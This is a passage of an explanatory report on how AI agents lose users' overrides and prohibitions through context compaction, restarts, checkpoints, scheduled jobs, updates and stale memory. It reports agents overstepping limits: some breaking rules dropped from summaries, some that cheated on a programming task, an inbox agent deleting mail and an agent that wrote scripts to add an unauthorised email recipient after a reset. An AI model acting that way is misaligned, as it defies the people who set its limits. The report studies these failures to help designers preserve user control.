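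The type of rule also made a large difference. For five ordinary company rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on sending email in any language but English, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points. For four safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, it raised them by 6 points. Models often refuse requests to break such safety rules because of their training, so the agent may behave properly even when the summary omits the rule. The smaller increase therefore doesn't show that the safety rules survived the summary any better.

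Most user overrides are more vulnerable to context loss than safety rules are, because the agent's training usually doesn't support them. If an agent loses the instruction "don't email the client this week", it has no reason of its own to avoid emailing the client. A test that uses dramatic safety rules could therefore make an agent seem much more reliable than it would be with a user's everyday instructions.

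Where the rules were stored also mattered. Using three models, Chen placed the same company rules in different parts of the input and then compacted it. Violations rose by 50 points when the rules were in a user instruction, 45 when they were in a memory entry, and 33 when they were in a tool's output. Violations did not rise when the rules were in the system message, because the harness did not compact that part. The memory result applies to memory text that the harness compacts along with the conversation. A product that reloads its memory file after compaction should do better.

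Chen deliberately made the compaction severe. As the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Few products would compress a long session into 15 words, so the results at 300 words may be closer to normal use, though about one in eight of those summaries still lost the rule.

### Repeated compaction

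An agent that works all day may compact its conversation many times. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, tested repeated compaction on 20 configuration files from public software projects. These files, such as CLAUDE.md, mix rules for a coding agent with commands and background information. The researchers used Claude Code's compaction command with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to halve each file five times in a row. The prompt asked the model to keep every safety rule word for word, but 53% of the rules remained after one round and 10% after five.

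If every rule had the same 53% chance in every round, independently of the others, the share left after five rounds would be

0.53⁵ ≈ 0.04, or 4%.

The actual figure is more than twice that. From the second round to the fifth, an average of about 66% of the remaining rules survived each round, compared with 53% in the first. This is probably because some rules are easier to lose than others. The first round removes many of the vulnerable ones, and the rest have wording or a position that helps them survive later rounds too. Compounding the first-round rate would therefore overstate the loss over many rounds, but an agent that has lost nine in ten of its rules is still unsafe.

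The test was harsh in some respects. Five halvings leave about 3% of the original text, so the rules survived at a higher rate than the text around them. The researchers also cut off any output beyond the length limit before counting the rules, so some rules counted as lost may have been in the part they cut. On a larger set of 50 files, keeping only the first half of each file preserved 50% of the rules, and keeping only the last half preserved 58%. A capable model instructed to protect the rules did about as well as keeping either half.

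The result shows how a model summarises text full of rules. It doesn't mean that Claude Code users lose their main CLAUDE.md this way, because the program reloads it.

The same paper suggests that compactors miss rules partly because many rules aren't phrased as commands. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" forbids certain prescriptions without containing a word like "never". In a separate test, GPT-5.4-mini recognised every rule phrased as a command but only 62% of the same rules phrased as statements of fact. The test involved labelling rather than summarising, but compactors probably have the same difficulty. A user who writes "the client is on leave until Monday" may mean it as an instruction not to call, but a compactor could easily treat it as background.

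In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied repeated compaction during real work. Their agents had to rebuild a program from a copy they could run but not read, under three rules: don't copy the program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules were in the first user message, and each summary replaced the whole history. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth, and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Each summary was based on the one before, so a missing rule was unlikely to return.

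On average, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) had introduced an earlier Codex model as the company's first trained to work across several context windows through compaction. Such training may help a model continue its task, but GPT-5.3-Codex, a later model in the series, still left nearly every prohibition out of its summaries. The upward trend may also look steeper than it is for any one model, because runs with many compactions may come mostly from the models that lose the most rules.

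Progress on the task was a poor indicator of whether an override had been lost. Salle and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction happened early and often or late and rarely. An agent can recover most of what it needs for the task by rereading its own files, but those files seldom record what it was told not to do.

The researchers found the same pattern in 44 real sessions between users and Claude Code. Users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction, and the next summary kept 81% of them. The summaries omitted only 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. The last two groups include most of what a user would call an override.

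### When the rule is still in the input

Compaction can delete an override, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever compaction discards no longer reaches the model in later steps of the session. An override can also fail through inattention, when the model receives the rule but doesn't follow it. This can happen even if the harness has never compacted the conversation.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models for inattention in a scripted session about a failing web application. In the second turn, the agent read a file with eight rules. Three required it to include something in every response, such as an incident number, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, which gave the agent a chance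 to break all eight rules.

In the best-known result, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of sessions at turn 5 and in 33% at turn 16. It included the required incident number every time over the same range. Gamage had results for individual rules from four models, and three showed this difference between prohibitions and requirements. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed the rules almost perfectly throughout, so the decline is not inevitable.

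The model in these sessions also received descriptions of 20 extra tools, which added about 10,000 tokens, so the number of turns alone doesn't explain the decline. Across the study, failures rose with the amount of text in the input, and the number of turns made almost no difference once Gamage accounted for this. With two other models, Gamage replaced the tool descriptions with neutral text of similar length and found that most of the effect came from the descriptions' content rather than their length. An agent connected to many services might therefore start to neglect a rule after only a few messages.

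Gamage attributes the decline to diluted attention, meaning the rule has less influence as other text accumulates. That fits the results, but the study measured the models' output, not their internal attention. The models' strong habit of using bullet points in reports may also be part of the explanation, since Mistral broke the rule in about a quarter of sessions even at turn 5. The rules concerned only format, which made violations easy to count, and Gamage acknowledges that security rules might decay at a different rate.

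There is some reason to think that "don't act until I tell you to" would hold up better than a rule about punctuation. In the inbox experiment, the agent obeyed the ban on deleting mail until the conversation reached 100,000 tokens, whereas Gamage's sessions never exceeded about 35,000. The two studies used different models, and one rule came directly from the user while the other came from a file. Still, the difference seems natural, because acting without permission takes a deliberate step and not just a slip into habit.

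Chen also tried to separate the effect of deleting a rule from the effect of the model not attending to it. GLM-5.1 never broke a visible rule in an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens, but that is too short to show much about a session that lasts all day.

Turning compaction off keeps the rule in the input, but the model may still overlook it among the additional text. Models tend to perform worse as their input grows, an effect known as context rot, so some agents compact before they have to. This shortens the input but may remove the rule. The section "Keeping the override in front of the model" covers ways to avoid this trade-off.

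### Why the results differ

The studies disagree considerably about how much a single compaction loses, partly because they compressed different material by very different amounts.

| Study | What the researchers compacted | How far | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inserted instructions | Long conversations, with one instruction at the start | Mostly from 100,000 tokens to the order of 500 | 17% on average |
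| Wang and colleagues, constraints from GitHub | Coding sessions of about 100,000 tokens | Similar | At most 28.6% |
| Chen | Short scripted sessions | To between 15 and 300 words | 23% to 88% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Configuration files | To half their length | 53% |
| Salle and colleagues, programming task | Agent sessions of 160,000 tokens or more | To one summary | About 69% |
| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | Users' sessions with Claude Code | As Claude Code did it | 81% |

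Compression explains some of this, but not the gap between 28.6% and 81%, since both figures come from long coding sessions with constraints that real people wrote. Part of the gap comes from what counted as a constraint. More than a third of the constraints in the Claude Code sessions described what to build, and summaries rarely lose such descriptions. Without them, the share kept falls from 81% to about 74%. Better summarising models probably account for much of the rest, because Wang and colleagues relied mainly on smaller ones. I expect a current commercial agent to do better than 28.6%, but the Claude Code figure comes from only 44 sessions.

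The studies' results also differ on which models summarise well. Claude Opus 4.6 lost about a sixth of the rules in the programming task, but the newer Opus 4.7 lost more than half of the rules in the configuration files. A good result in one set-up is therefore weak evidence about another.

The studies also differ on whether losing a rule leads agents to break it. The inbox experiment and Chen's edited summaries suggest that it does. In the programming task, however, the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule may sometimes cause its loss, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary. Both explanations can be true, since Chen's agents obeyed every visible rule, so only losing a rule could change their behaviour, while the programming agents had a strong incentive to cheat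 from the start.

Most of these experiments were artificial in ways that could have skewed the results in either direction. Wang and colleagues built each ordinary chat in their main test by joining about 128 separate conversations. They matched these by topic, but the chat was still less coherent than a real session, which may have made a single instruction easier to lose. The simulated user in the inbox experiment only told the agent to continue, while a real user might notice a mistake and repeat the rule. The summaries in the programming task replaced everything, including the user's messages, so the losses may be higher than in a harness that keeps those messages, such as Codex.

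The study of real Claude Code sessions avoids most of these problems, but the researchers checked only whether each constraint was in the next summary, not whether the agent later broke it. None of the studies measures how often compaction causes a deployed agent to violate a user's override.

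## How restarts, scheduled jobs and updates bring old defaults back

A restart is more likely to reverse a user's override than to lose it, because the harness may rebuild the agent from a copy saved before the user's decision. When that happens, a cancelled job runs again or a withdrawn permission returns, usually without any message to the user.

### Resuming a session

When a user resumes a Codex session, the harness rebuilds the model's input from a saved log. The log includes the conversation, which should come back unchanged. It can also include developer messages, in which Codex lists the model's permissions, the personality the user has chosen and how the model should collaborate. These messages can be out of date if the user has changed the settings since Codex wrote them.

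The Codex developer charley-oai (2026), in *core*, found that old developer messages could return in this way, and fixed the fault with pull request 10574 (a proposed code change that other developers review). If the log of a compacted session held no replacement history, Codex wrote new developer messages on resuming. If the log did hold a replacement history, as it does after compaction on OpenAI's servers, Codex reused it unchanged, including the old developer messages. Someone who had switched to stricter permissions could then resume with model input that still described the looser ones.

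On February 6, 2026, OpenAI merged a change that makes Codex delete every developer message from a compacted history and insert new ones based on the current settings. Codex does this both when it compacts a conversation on the server and when it rebuilds one from the log. OpenAI put off fixing a related fault that gave the first turn after a resume the same instructions twice.

The discussion of the change doesn't mention any user being harmed. A developer message only describes permissions, so if the harness also checks each action against the real ones, a model with outdated text will try a forbidden action and fail. The risk is greater for settings that exist only as text, such as the collaboration mode. The fix also doesn't restore a prohibition typed in chat, because that is a user message and comes back only if the saved history still contains it.

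The same pull request, meant to remove old permissions, could also have erased the record of a user's decision to stop. When a user interrupts Codex, the harness adds a marker to the conversation to record that the turn was aborted. An automated review by Codex warned that the new code dropped this marker because it kept only ordinary user messages during compaction on the user's own machine. Without the marker, the request looks unfinished, and the model could resume work the user had stopped. The review examined a draft, so the released version may not have had the flaw.

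A context reset can also remove the task itself. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) quotes the October 17, 2026 entry from OpenAI's index of misalignment reports about its own agents. After a reset in the middle of a task, an agent "pursued an unrelated malicious email task" and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an outgoing email. It never ran the scripts or sent an email.

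The quoted entry doesn't include a cause or any mention of an override. The agent may have picked up the email task from text left in its workspace, but that is a guess. As Zava points out, a single case can't show how often this happens. It does show that an agent that loses its task might not stop and ask for it, so a designer can't count on the agent to consult the user after a reset.

Zava gives an example of a more ordinary failure, in which an agent may read invoices and write a report on the discrepancies, but may not edit the invoices. After a reset, its summary reads only "finish reconciling the invoices", which the agent might naturally do by correcting them. Zava recommends treating the next turn as a new session for permissions, with the harness reloading the original assignment before the agent uses any tool (see "Recording the override and enforcing it outside the model").

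### Restoring a checkpoint

Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint at 10:00. At 10:04 the user writes "don't email the client". At 10:07 the process crashes, and the harness restores the 10:00 state, which doesn't include the user's message. The agent carries on with its 10:00 plan, which may include an email to the client, and nothing in its input suggests that seven minutes are missing.

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can erase an override the user gave after the checkpoint was saved, but it doesn't reverse what the agent did in that time. If the agent sent an email at 10:02 and is then restored to its 10:00 state, the email is still in the recipient's inbox, but the agent has no record of it and may send it again.

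How often this happens depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. If the harness saves one every T minutes, a crash comes on average T/2 minutes after the last one and erases the overrides from that time. With c crashes a day, and 1,440 minutes in a day, the share of overrides lost is

c × (T/2) / 1,440.

If an agent saves a checkpoint every 10 minutes and crashes once a day, each crash erases an average of 5 minutes of overrides out of the day's 1,440, or about 0.35%. A service whose users make 1,000 overrides a day would lose about 3.5 a day, or about 21 with hourly checkpoints.

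The formula assumes that crashes are unrelated to overrides, which is optimistic. People often restart an agent because it is misbehaving, usually just after telling it to stop. If a restart comes m minutes after an override, and m is less than T, the chance that no checkpoint fell between them is 1 − m/T. In the example the gap was three minutes, so an override given at a random moment would have had a 70% chance of being lost. The risk is therefore high for overrides given in an emergency, even though the daily average is low.

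Saving more often helps with crashes. A harness that saves after every step can lose at most the overrides given during one step. But frequent saving doesn't help when someone deliberately goes back to an older checkpoint, perhaps to undo a bad edit, because every override given since then disappears. Saving each override separately as soon as the user gives it, and excluding it from rollbacks, is more reliable.

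Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* describes how the Hermes agent avoids repeating a scheduled job after its job list is rolled back. Hermes keeps its scheduled jobs in a file called jobs.json and a history of their runs in a separate database. If someone restores an old copy of the file, it may list a completed run as due. Hermes looks up the run's exact scheduled time in the database and skips the run if it is recorded there as completed. This protection fails if Hermes has already deleted that part of the history, or if the user also restores the database from an old backup.

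This prevents repeated work, but it probably doesn't protect a cancellation. Hermes records a job's paused status in jobs.json, so if the user pauses a job on Tuesday and then restores Monday's file, the file lists the job as active. The database wouldn't show that the job had been paused, because the runs that the user prevented never took place. The documentation describes no other check, so the job would presumably start running again, as would a job deleted on Tuesday. A deletion marker kept outside the file would prevent this.

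### Scheduled jobs after a restart

Schedules in OpenClaw and Hermes survive a restart, but the scheduler then has to handle the runs it missed.

Nous Research's *Cron Internals* describes how Hermes handles late jobs. Its scheduler looks for due jobs every 60 seconds. A recurring job still runs if it is late by up to half the interval between runs, though this limit is never less than two minutes or more than two hours. Beyond that limit, Hermes combines all the missed runs into a single catch-up run, unless the user has turned catch-up off. When OpenClaw starts, it reschedules overdue agent jobs instead of running them immediately.

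Hermes doesn't make up missed runs while a job is paused, but resuming the job can trigger one. Suppose a user wants to skip today's 9:00 report, so they pause the job at 8:00 and resume it at noon. Hermes still treats the 9:00 run as due. Because that run is now three hours late, past the two-hour limit, Hermes makes one catch-up run, and the report the user wanted to skip arrives shortly after noon.

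The documentation describes this behaviour, and some users will want it. Someone who pauses a job during maintenance probably wants the missed run afterwards. But the pause command doesn't record whether the user meant to delay the run or skip it. Turning catch-up off makes Hermes log a skipped run instead, and a product could also ask the user which they want when they resume the job.

Hermes has a similar emergency stop, the command "hermes pause". While it is on, no scheduled runs start and any work that comes due waits until somebody lifts the stop, but runs already in progress continue. If an administrator uses it because a job is emailing the wrong people, the current run keeps sending emails, and the job runs again after the stop is lifted. To prevent both, the administrator has to cancel the current run and pause or remove the job before lifting the stop.

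A job that starts correctly may still lack the user's rules. Scheduled jobs often run without the chat, and putting a rule in a file helps only if the job loads that file. Nous Research notes that each scheduled run in Hermes loads the agent's persistent memory, but doesn't load project instruction files such as CLAUDE.md unless the user gives the job a working directory. OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)* describes a "light context" option that leaves out the workspace's instruction files to keep simple jobs small. With either product, an agent could follow a rule in chat and then break it in a scheduled job.

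Starting each run afresh can remove a user's restrictions along with an agent's permissions. According to OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026, an isolated job doesn't carry over elevated privileges or rules about sending messages from its earlier session. Dropping the privileges is sensible, because permission for one run shouldn't extend to unattended ones, but losing a sending rule could remove a restriction that the user still wanted.

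OpenClaw later adopted a better method for some permissions, described in its *v2026.8.1* release notes. A scheduled job that uses connected tools can keep at most the access it had when the user created or reauthorised it, and the harness checks that access against current policy and approvals on every run. A restart therefore can't bring back access that the user has since revoked.

### Retries, fallbacks and repairs

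Recovery logic has to distinguish a run that failed from one that the user stopped. If the user presses Stop, OpenClaw records that as the reason the run ended and doesn't retry it. If a restart interrupts a run, OpenClaw may give the job one fresh retry, but only if the job is on a time schedule, is still enabled and hasn't changed since, and the run hadn't begun delivering its result. OpenClaw asks the agent to check what it has already done before continuing, because OpenClaw can't guarantee that an interrupted action happens only once.

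This rule doesn't account for a user who stops an agent by killing its process, as Summer Yue did. The scheduler can't distinguish that from a power cut. Yue's session was a chat, so the rule would not have covered it, but a scheduled job killed the same way could qualify for a retry when OpenClaw next started. To prevent that, the user would also have to disable or remove the job.

Hermes is more cautious. It marks an interrupted run as "unknown" and never repeats it automatically, although the job's next scheduled run goes ahead. When a recurring job can't reach the model, Hermes retries it after 5, 15 and 30 minutes, but only if the run failed before making any model calls, so the retry can't duplicate an action. Some wanted work therefore stays undone after a genuine crash, which seems acceptable for jobs that send or delete things. For a job that only writes a report, OpenClaw's retry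 would do little harm.

Fallbacks can also reverse an override. A user may tie a job to a particular model or provider, perhaps because only that company may receive a client's files. According to Nous Research, Hermes could previously run the job on another provider if the chosen one failed, and report the switch in a single line of the output. Now the run fails and the user gets an alert. In OpenClaw, according to its May 2026 documentation, naming a model for a job sets only the first choice, and the general list of fallbacks still applies unless the user gives that job an empty list. A user could easily mistake the model setting for a restriction.

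Repairing a damaged job file can also discard a user's decision. If jobs.json is malformed, Hermes removes invalid entries and corrects the count of completed runs, or sets the count to zero if it is unreadable. Suppose a user limits a job to five runs and the count becomes unreadable after four. The repaired job can then run five more times, for a total of nine. Hermes logs a warning for each repair, but a user who doesn't read the logs won't find out from the job itself.

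As of April 2026, OpenClaw loaded its scheduled-job file into memory and wrote it back after changes. A user who switched a job off by editing the file while OpenClaw was running could lose the edit at the program's next write, so the documentation warned users to edit the file only while the program was stopped. OpenClaw later split job definitions and their running state into two files, with a warning that older versions might treat the jobs as new. A user who went back to an older version to escape a bad update could therefore also lose the scheduler's record of what had already run. OpenClaw has since moved its jobs to a database.

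### Stopped jobs that came back

The release notes for OpenClaw 2026.8.1 show that its scheduler has not always behaved as documented. The table lists some of the fixes and the fault that each title implies.

| Title of the fix | Probable fault before it |
|---|---|
| "prevent retired scheduled jobs from running after Gateway restart" | A job that should have ended ran again after a restart |
| "Prevent completed cron jobs from rerunning after restart" | A finished job repeated its work |
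| "Stop edited cron schedules from replaying old slots" | A job ran at a time the user had changed |
| "Publish cron removals only after durable deletion" | OpenClaw reported a job as removed before the deletion was safely on disk |
| "Stop active cron runs when jobs are removed or disabled" | A run continued after the user had switched its job off |

The first fix in the table is the clearest evidence that a restart can revive a job, but "retired" may include jobs that OpenClaw itself replaced as well as those a user cancelled. Its title also doesn't show how many people the fault affected or whether a revived job did any damage. The fix for removals suggests one way a user's decision could be undone. If the program crashed after confirming a removal but before saving it, the job would still be in the store at the next start.

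The same release notes also list many faults of the opposite kind, in which wanted jobs disappeared. One fix preserves queued jobs across restarts, and another preserves reminders that the user has rescheduled. A scheduler could prevent these losses by recovering every job it finds, but it would then revive cancelled jobs too. It can avoid both faults only by keeping a reliable record of why each job stopped. OpenClaw now aims to do this, and according to the notes, deleted jobs, completed runs and old schedules stay retired after a restart.

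### Updates that change the user's settings

An update can replace the file that contains an override, or the program that reads it. Adobe's *Keep custom schedulers disabled after upgrade or reinstall* describes an example in Adobe Experience Manager, the company's system for managing websites. Upgrades and reinstallations overwrite or reset the scheduler settings, so custom schedulers that an administrator had disabled become active again and their jobs run unexpectedly.

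This is conventional software, but an agent's job list could fail in the same way. Adobe advises administrators to disable each scheduler again and keep a list of what to check after future upgrades. That works only if the administrator knows about the problem and remembers the list. Neither step would be needed if the update saved the administrator's values first and restored them afterwards.

Tkachenko's *Windows Copilot now ignores its turn off policy* quotes a developer who reported in 2025 that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's AI coding assistant, had enabled itself in every open window of the VS Code editor. The developer had been switching it on only for particular windows because some clients had not agreed to share their code with third parties. The developer feared that Copilot had copied files containing passwords and keys, but didn't know whether it had.

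This is one user's report, and it doesn't establish whether an update, a synchronised setting or something else caused the change. But it does show why the scope of an override matters. The developer wanted Copilot on in some windows and off in others. If a product stores a single value for the whole editor, it can't record that choice, and turning Copilot on in one window turns it on in all of them.

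Tkachenko also describes a complaint about the separate Copilot app in Windows. A user had disabled it through Group Policy, the system administrators use to control settings on Windows computers, but it came back. This probably happened because Microsoft had changed how it built Copilot, and the old policy did not apply to the new app. To remove it, users now had to uninstall it with a command-line tool.

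If that explanation is right, the policy was still on the computer with the value the administrator had chosen, but the new program didn't read it. Checking that a setting survives an update would miss this failure. A developer who replaces a component has to find the settings that governed the old one and make the new one apply them.

OpenClaw made a change of this kind in version 2026.8.1. Earlier versions read HEARTBEAT.md, a file in which users listed what the agent should do at its regular check-ins. The new version stores these lists in its database and no longer reads the file while running. Users have to run a repair command to transfer their valid entries. Until they do, a rule that exists only in HEARTBEAT.md, such as "don't reply to anyone at night", has no effect, even though the user can still see it in the file.

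Firefox is a more encouraging example. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* announced a new settings page for Firefox 148, released on February 24, 2026, where users can block AI features one at a time or all at once with a single switch. Mozilla promises that these choices "stay in place across updates". This is a promise rather than a test result, and a browser's settings are simpler than an agent's. But it is a public commitment that users can hold Mozilla to, and few agent vendors make one.

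According to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*, the single switch also blocks new AI features by default for as long as it is on, though the user can make exceptions for individual features. If Mozilla had offered only a separate switch for each feature, a user who had turned them all off would have no recorded decision about a feature added later, and it could arrive switched on. Blocking a feature that runs on the user's own computer also deletes any model Firefox has downloaded for it.

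Firefox's AI controls don't cover older kinds of machine learning in the browser, and extensions can still use outside AI services. A user who expects "block AI" to cover everything may notice one of these features still working and think that Firefox has reversed the choice, when the choice never applied to that feature.

### Why "never set" differs from "off"

An update can change a default without changing users' own choices only if the software can distinguish "never set" from "off". This requires storing "off" as a written value, as recommended in the first section, and having every part of the program read a missing field as "never set".

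In OpenClaw, some older scheduled-job records had no "enabled" field, and the scheduler treated them as disabled, so those jobs didn't run. In *fix(cron): treat missing enabled as true in update()*, eternauta1337 and Hoffman changed this check throughout the scheduler. The table shows the difference.

| Stored value of "enabled" | Old test: run if the value is true | New test: run unless the value is false |
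|---|---|---|
| True | Runs | Runs |
| False | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |
| Missing | Doesn't run | Runs |

The new test suits old records, since a user who never switched a job off presumably still wants it. But it makes losing a "false" value more dangerous. Some data formats omit false values to save space. If a backup or format conversion did that here, every job the user had disabled would be missing the field, and OpenClaw would run it. Under the old test, those jobs would have stayed off. A developer who adopts the new test therefore needs to check that nothing that writes or copies the records drops false values.

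Ultimate Cron, a scheduling module for the website system Drupal, ran jobs that users had disabled because its code checked the wrong field. In *when running cron job using drush i noticed that disabled jobs also*, amme traced the fault to a line that ran a job if its "disabled" field was empty. The job had no such field, so the check always passed. The user's decision was stored in the job's status, and amme's fix was to check that instead.

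Settings that can inherit a value need three states. In Hermes, a user can set the header on a job's messages to on, off or inherit, and only "inherit" follows the general setting when it changes. The programming interface accepts true, false or null for these, and it rejects the word "false" sent as text. Many programming languages treat any non-empty text as true, so a careless program could otherwise read "false" as "on".

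A setting can also be unreadable, for example because a configuration file is damaged. The software then can't determine whether the user made a choice, so it shouldn't assume that they made none. If a Hermes user has never chosen which tools scheduled jobs may use, Hermes applies its built-in defaults. If the user has chosen but Hermes can't read the choice, the run fails and Hermes records an error, because continuing could give the job every tool, including those the user had removed.

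## How long-term memory keeps the old preference alive

A memory store survives resets and restarts, so it is a natural place to keep an override. But it also keeps what the agent recorded before the override. For example, an agent might note in March that "user likes weekly summaries", and in June the user might say "stop sending the weekly summary". Unless something removes the March entry or marks it as outdated, the store can hold both statements, and a new session may load either, both or neither.

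### One override, four places to lose it

*Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026), a newsletter issue sponsored by a company that sells agent memory, describes a memory store as a cycle of four steps: saving what seems useful, finding the entries relevant to a new task, giving them to the model, and correcting or retiring outdated entries. The request about the weekly summary can fail at any of these steps.

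The agent may save nothing when the user makes the request. ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in 2024, relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to "remember" a trip. "Stop sending the weekly summary" has no such cue, so a similar agent could agree, skip this week's summary and leave the March entry as the only one on the subject. Some harnesses give the agent another chance to save. According to AAIF's *Agent memory*, OpenClaw can prompt the agent to write important information to its memory files before compaction, but the model still decides what is important.

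The agent may also record the user's decision too narrowly or too broadly. "User didn't want this week's summary" turns a permanent decision into a single exception, while "user dislikes summaries" might stop a project summary that the user needs. AI Engineer's guide to agent memory warns that a request for bullet points in one report does not justify a standing preference for them everywhere. The guide recommends storing a claim's scope and source, and whether the user stated it or the agent inferred it. In the example, the agent may have inferred the March entry from a polite "thanks", whereas the user stated the June decision outright.

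Harnesses often rank entries by how closely they resemble the current task, and both entries resemble "prepare the weekly summary". A close match is on the right topic but may no longer be true. If the agent noted the old preference six times during the spring and the harness loads the five closest matches, the single entry from June may not be among them. The harness may also miss the June entry if the scheduled job's prompt is "collect this week's sales figures and email them to the team", because the two share hardly any words.

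If both entries reach the model, it has to choose between them. Dates would usually show which one to follow, but a memory file may not include any, and a model might then compromise by sending a shorter summary.

Tidying the store can also preserve the old preference. A merge might produce "user likes weekly summaries but has sometimes asked to pause them", which is accurate but doesn't tell the agent what to do now. A cleanup might delete the June entry as a passing remark and keep the March one because it appears more often. Even if the March entry is deleted, a later pass can write the preference again from old conversations if they are still on disk, unless the store keeps a deletion marker.

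### An experiment in which memory did worse than none

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measures how outdated memory entries affect an agent's results and presents a method, also called TEPA, for retiring them. In the main experiment, a simulated agent worked through 160 tasks in four phases of 40. A hidden rule determined which tool would succeed at each task. The rule was stable at first, then changed slightly, then reversed completely, and then returned to its original form. The agent could see only whether it had succeeded. The researchers ran the sequence 50 times with different random seeds.

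The study compared several ways of managing memory and also tested a version of the agent with no memory. Append-only memory keeps every entry in use. Last-write-wins keeps one entry per topic and replaces it when a new one arrives. TEPA archives entries that recent results contradict, so the agent no longer retrieves them but an investigator can still read them.

The table shows the share of tasks each got right. The first two columns of results cover only the phase of complete reversal.

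| Method | Hidden tool rule | User preferences | Facts stated outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only | 0.210 | 0.138 | 0.583 |
| Last-write-wins | 0.210 | Not reported | 0.890 |
| No memory | 0.309 | 0.837 | Not reported |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.872 | 0.890 |

With the hidden rule reversed, an agent that remembered everything did about a third worse than one that remembered nothing. Nobody told the agent the new facts, so it had to discover from its own failures that a different tool now worked. Bronsdon reports these two figures as the result "once facts changed", which could give the impression that the agent had been told. The result also held with real files and real software tools, where append-only memory scored 0.203, no memory 0.298 and TEPA 0.950.

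Last-write-wins should have handled the reversal, since any new entry would have replaced the old one. It failed because it saved only successes, and in most cases the agent never wrote a new entry after the reversal. The agent retrieved the old entry, used the old tool and failed. The failure produced no new entry, so the next task began with the same outdated advice.

TEPA avoids this loop by counting failures against the entry that led to them. It estimates how reliable an entry is as

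(successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2),

and retires the entry if the estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five results. That test alone would be slow. An entry with ten successes behind it would need 25 failures before TEPA retired it. So TEPA also retires an entry when its recent success rate falls below 0.34, provided there are at least three results on the same topic. It got about 38 of the 40 tasks right in the reversed phase, and most of its errors came in the first few attempts after the change.

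A product that saves only what the agent did successfully can make the same mistake as last-write-wins. It saves a completed task each time the agent sends a weekly summary, but unless it also records complaints and cancellations, it has no record of the summaries the agent correctly didn't send or of the user's irritation at receiving one.

### What the experiment means for user decisions

An explicit override is easier to handle than a hidden rule, because the user has announced the change. The last column of the table shows the closest test to this situation, in which the memory received new facts directly and a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered questions about them. Simple replacement did exactly as well as TEPA, and both did far better than append-only memory. A designer who reliably records each override and replaces the entry it contradicts may therefore need nothing more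 elaborate.

In the test with stated facts, a method that favoured the most recent memories scored only 0.510, below append-only memory. Recency across the whole store is a poor guide because newer entries may be unrelated to older ones. Yesterday's note about a restaurant, for example, doesn't replace June's decision about the weekly summary. It helps to identify when two entries concern the same thing and one has replaced the other.

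The data in these experiments followed a fixed format, which made it easy to recognise when two entries concerned the same thing, but users don't speak that way. "Stop sending the weekly summary" and "the Friday digest is great" may refer to the same email, and software that files them under different topics will keep both. When Zhou and colleagues deliberately corrupted 20% of the topic labels, TEPA's score with the hidden rule fell from 0.950 to 0.777. With a very large memory, TEPA answered no questions correctly, while append-only memory answered 35% correctly, although that test used at most 100 questions.

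Across all four phases of the preference test, TEPA scored 0.910, only 0.002 more than an agent without memory. The agent without memory probably did so well because each session supplied fresh feedback about what the user wanted, with no old profile to contradict it. A scheduled job that runs at six in the morning has no such feedback. Without memory, it would send the summary if that is the default, so turning memory off is a poor remedy for a lost override. The tests of hidden rules and preferences also used simple programs in place of a language model, which isolates the effect of memory but doesn't show how often a real model would follow an outdated entry it could see was old.

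The paper's mathematics gives a way to estimate that. Let r be the probability that the old entry reaches the model along with the new one, and f the probability that the model then follows the old one. Keeping the old entry in use adds errors in at least

r × f

of cases, compared with retiring it. If the March entry is retrieved for 60% of the weekly runs and the agent follows it half the time, the user receives an unwanted summary in 30% of weeks, or about 16 times a year. Memory becomes worse than having none when r × f is greater than the benefit of the entries that are still correct. These percentages are invented, but a developer could measure both for a particular product. Better retrieval reduces the harm only if it lowers r for outdated entries, and a search that is merely better at finding relevant text may raise it.

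### Rewriting memories between sessions

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell products that revise an agent's memories in the background, a process they call dreaming. A model reads earlier conversations and existing memories, then writes a new version of the memory for later sessions. OpenAI's *Dreaming* says the first version came to ChatGPT in April 2025 and announces a much more capable one, released in June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced its own version on May 6, 2026, for Managed Agents, a service where developers run agents built with Claude.

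Dreaming addresses a weakness of memory stores, whose entries can go out of date. In OpenAI's example, a user mentions a coming trip to Singapore. If the entry isn't revised, ChatGPT recommends restaurants there long after the user has gone home. Dreaming changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

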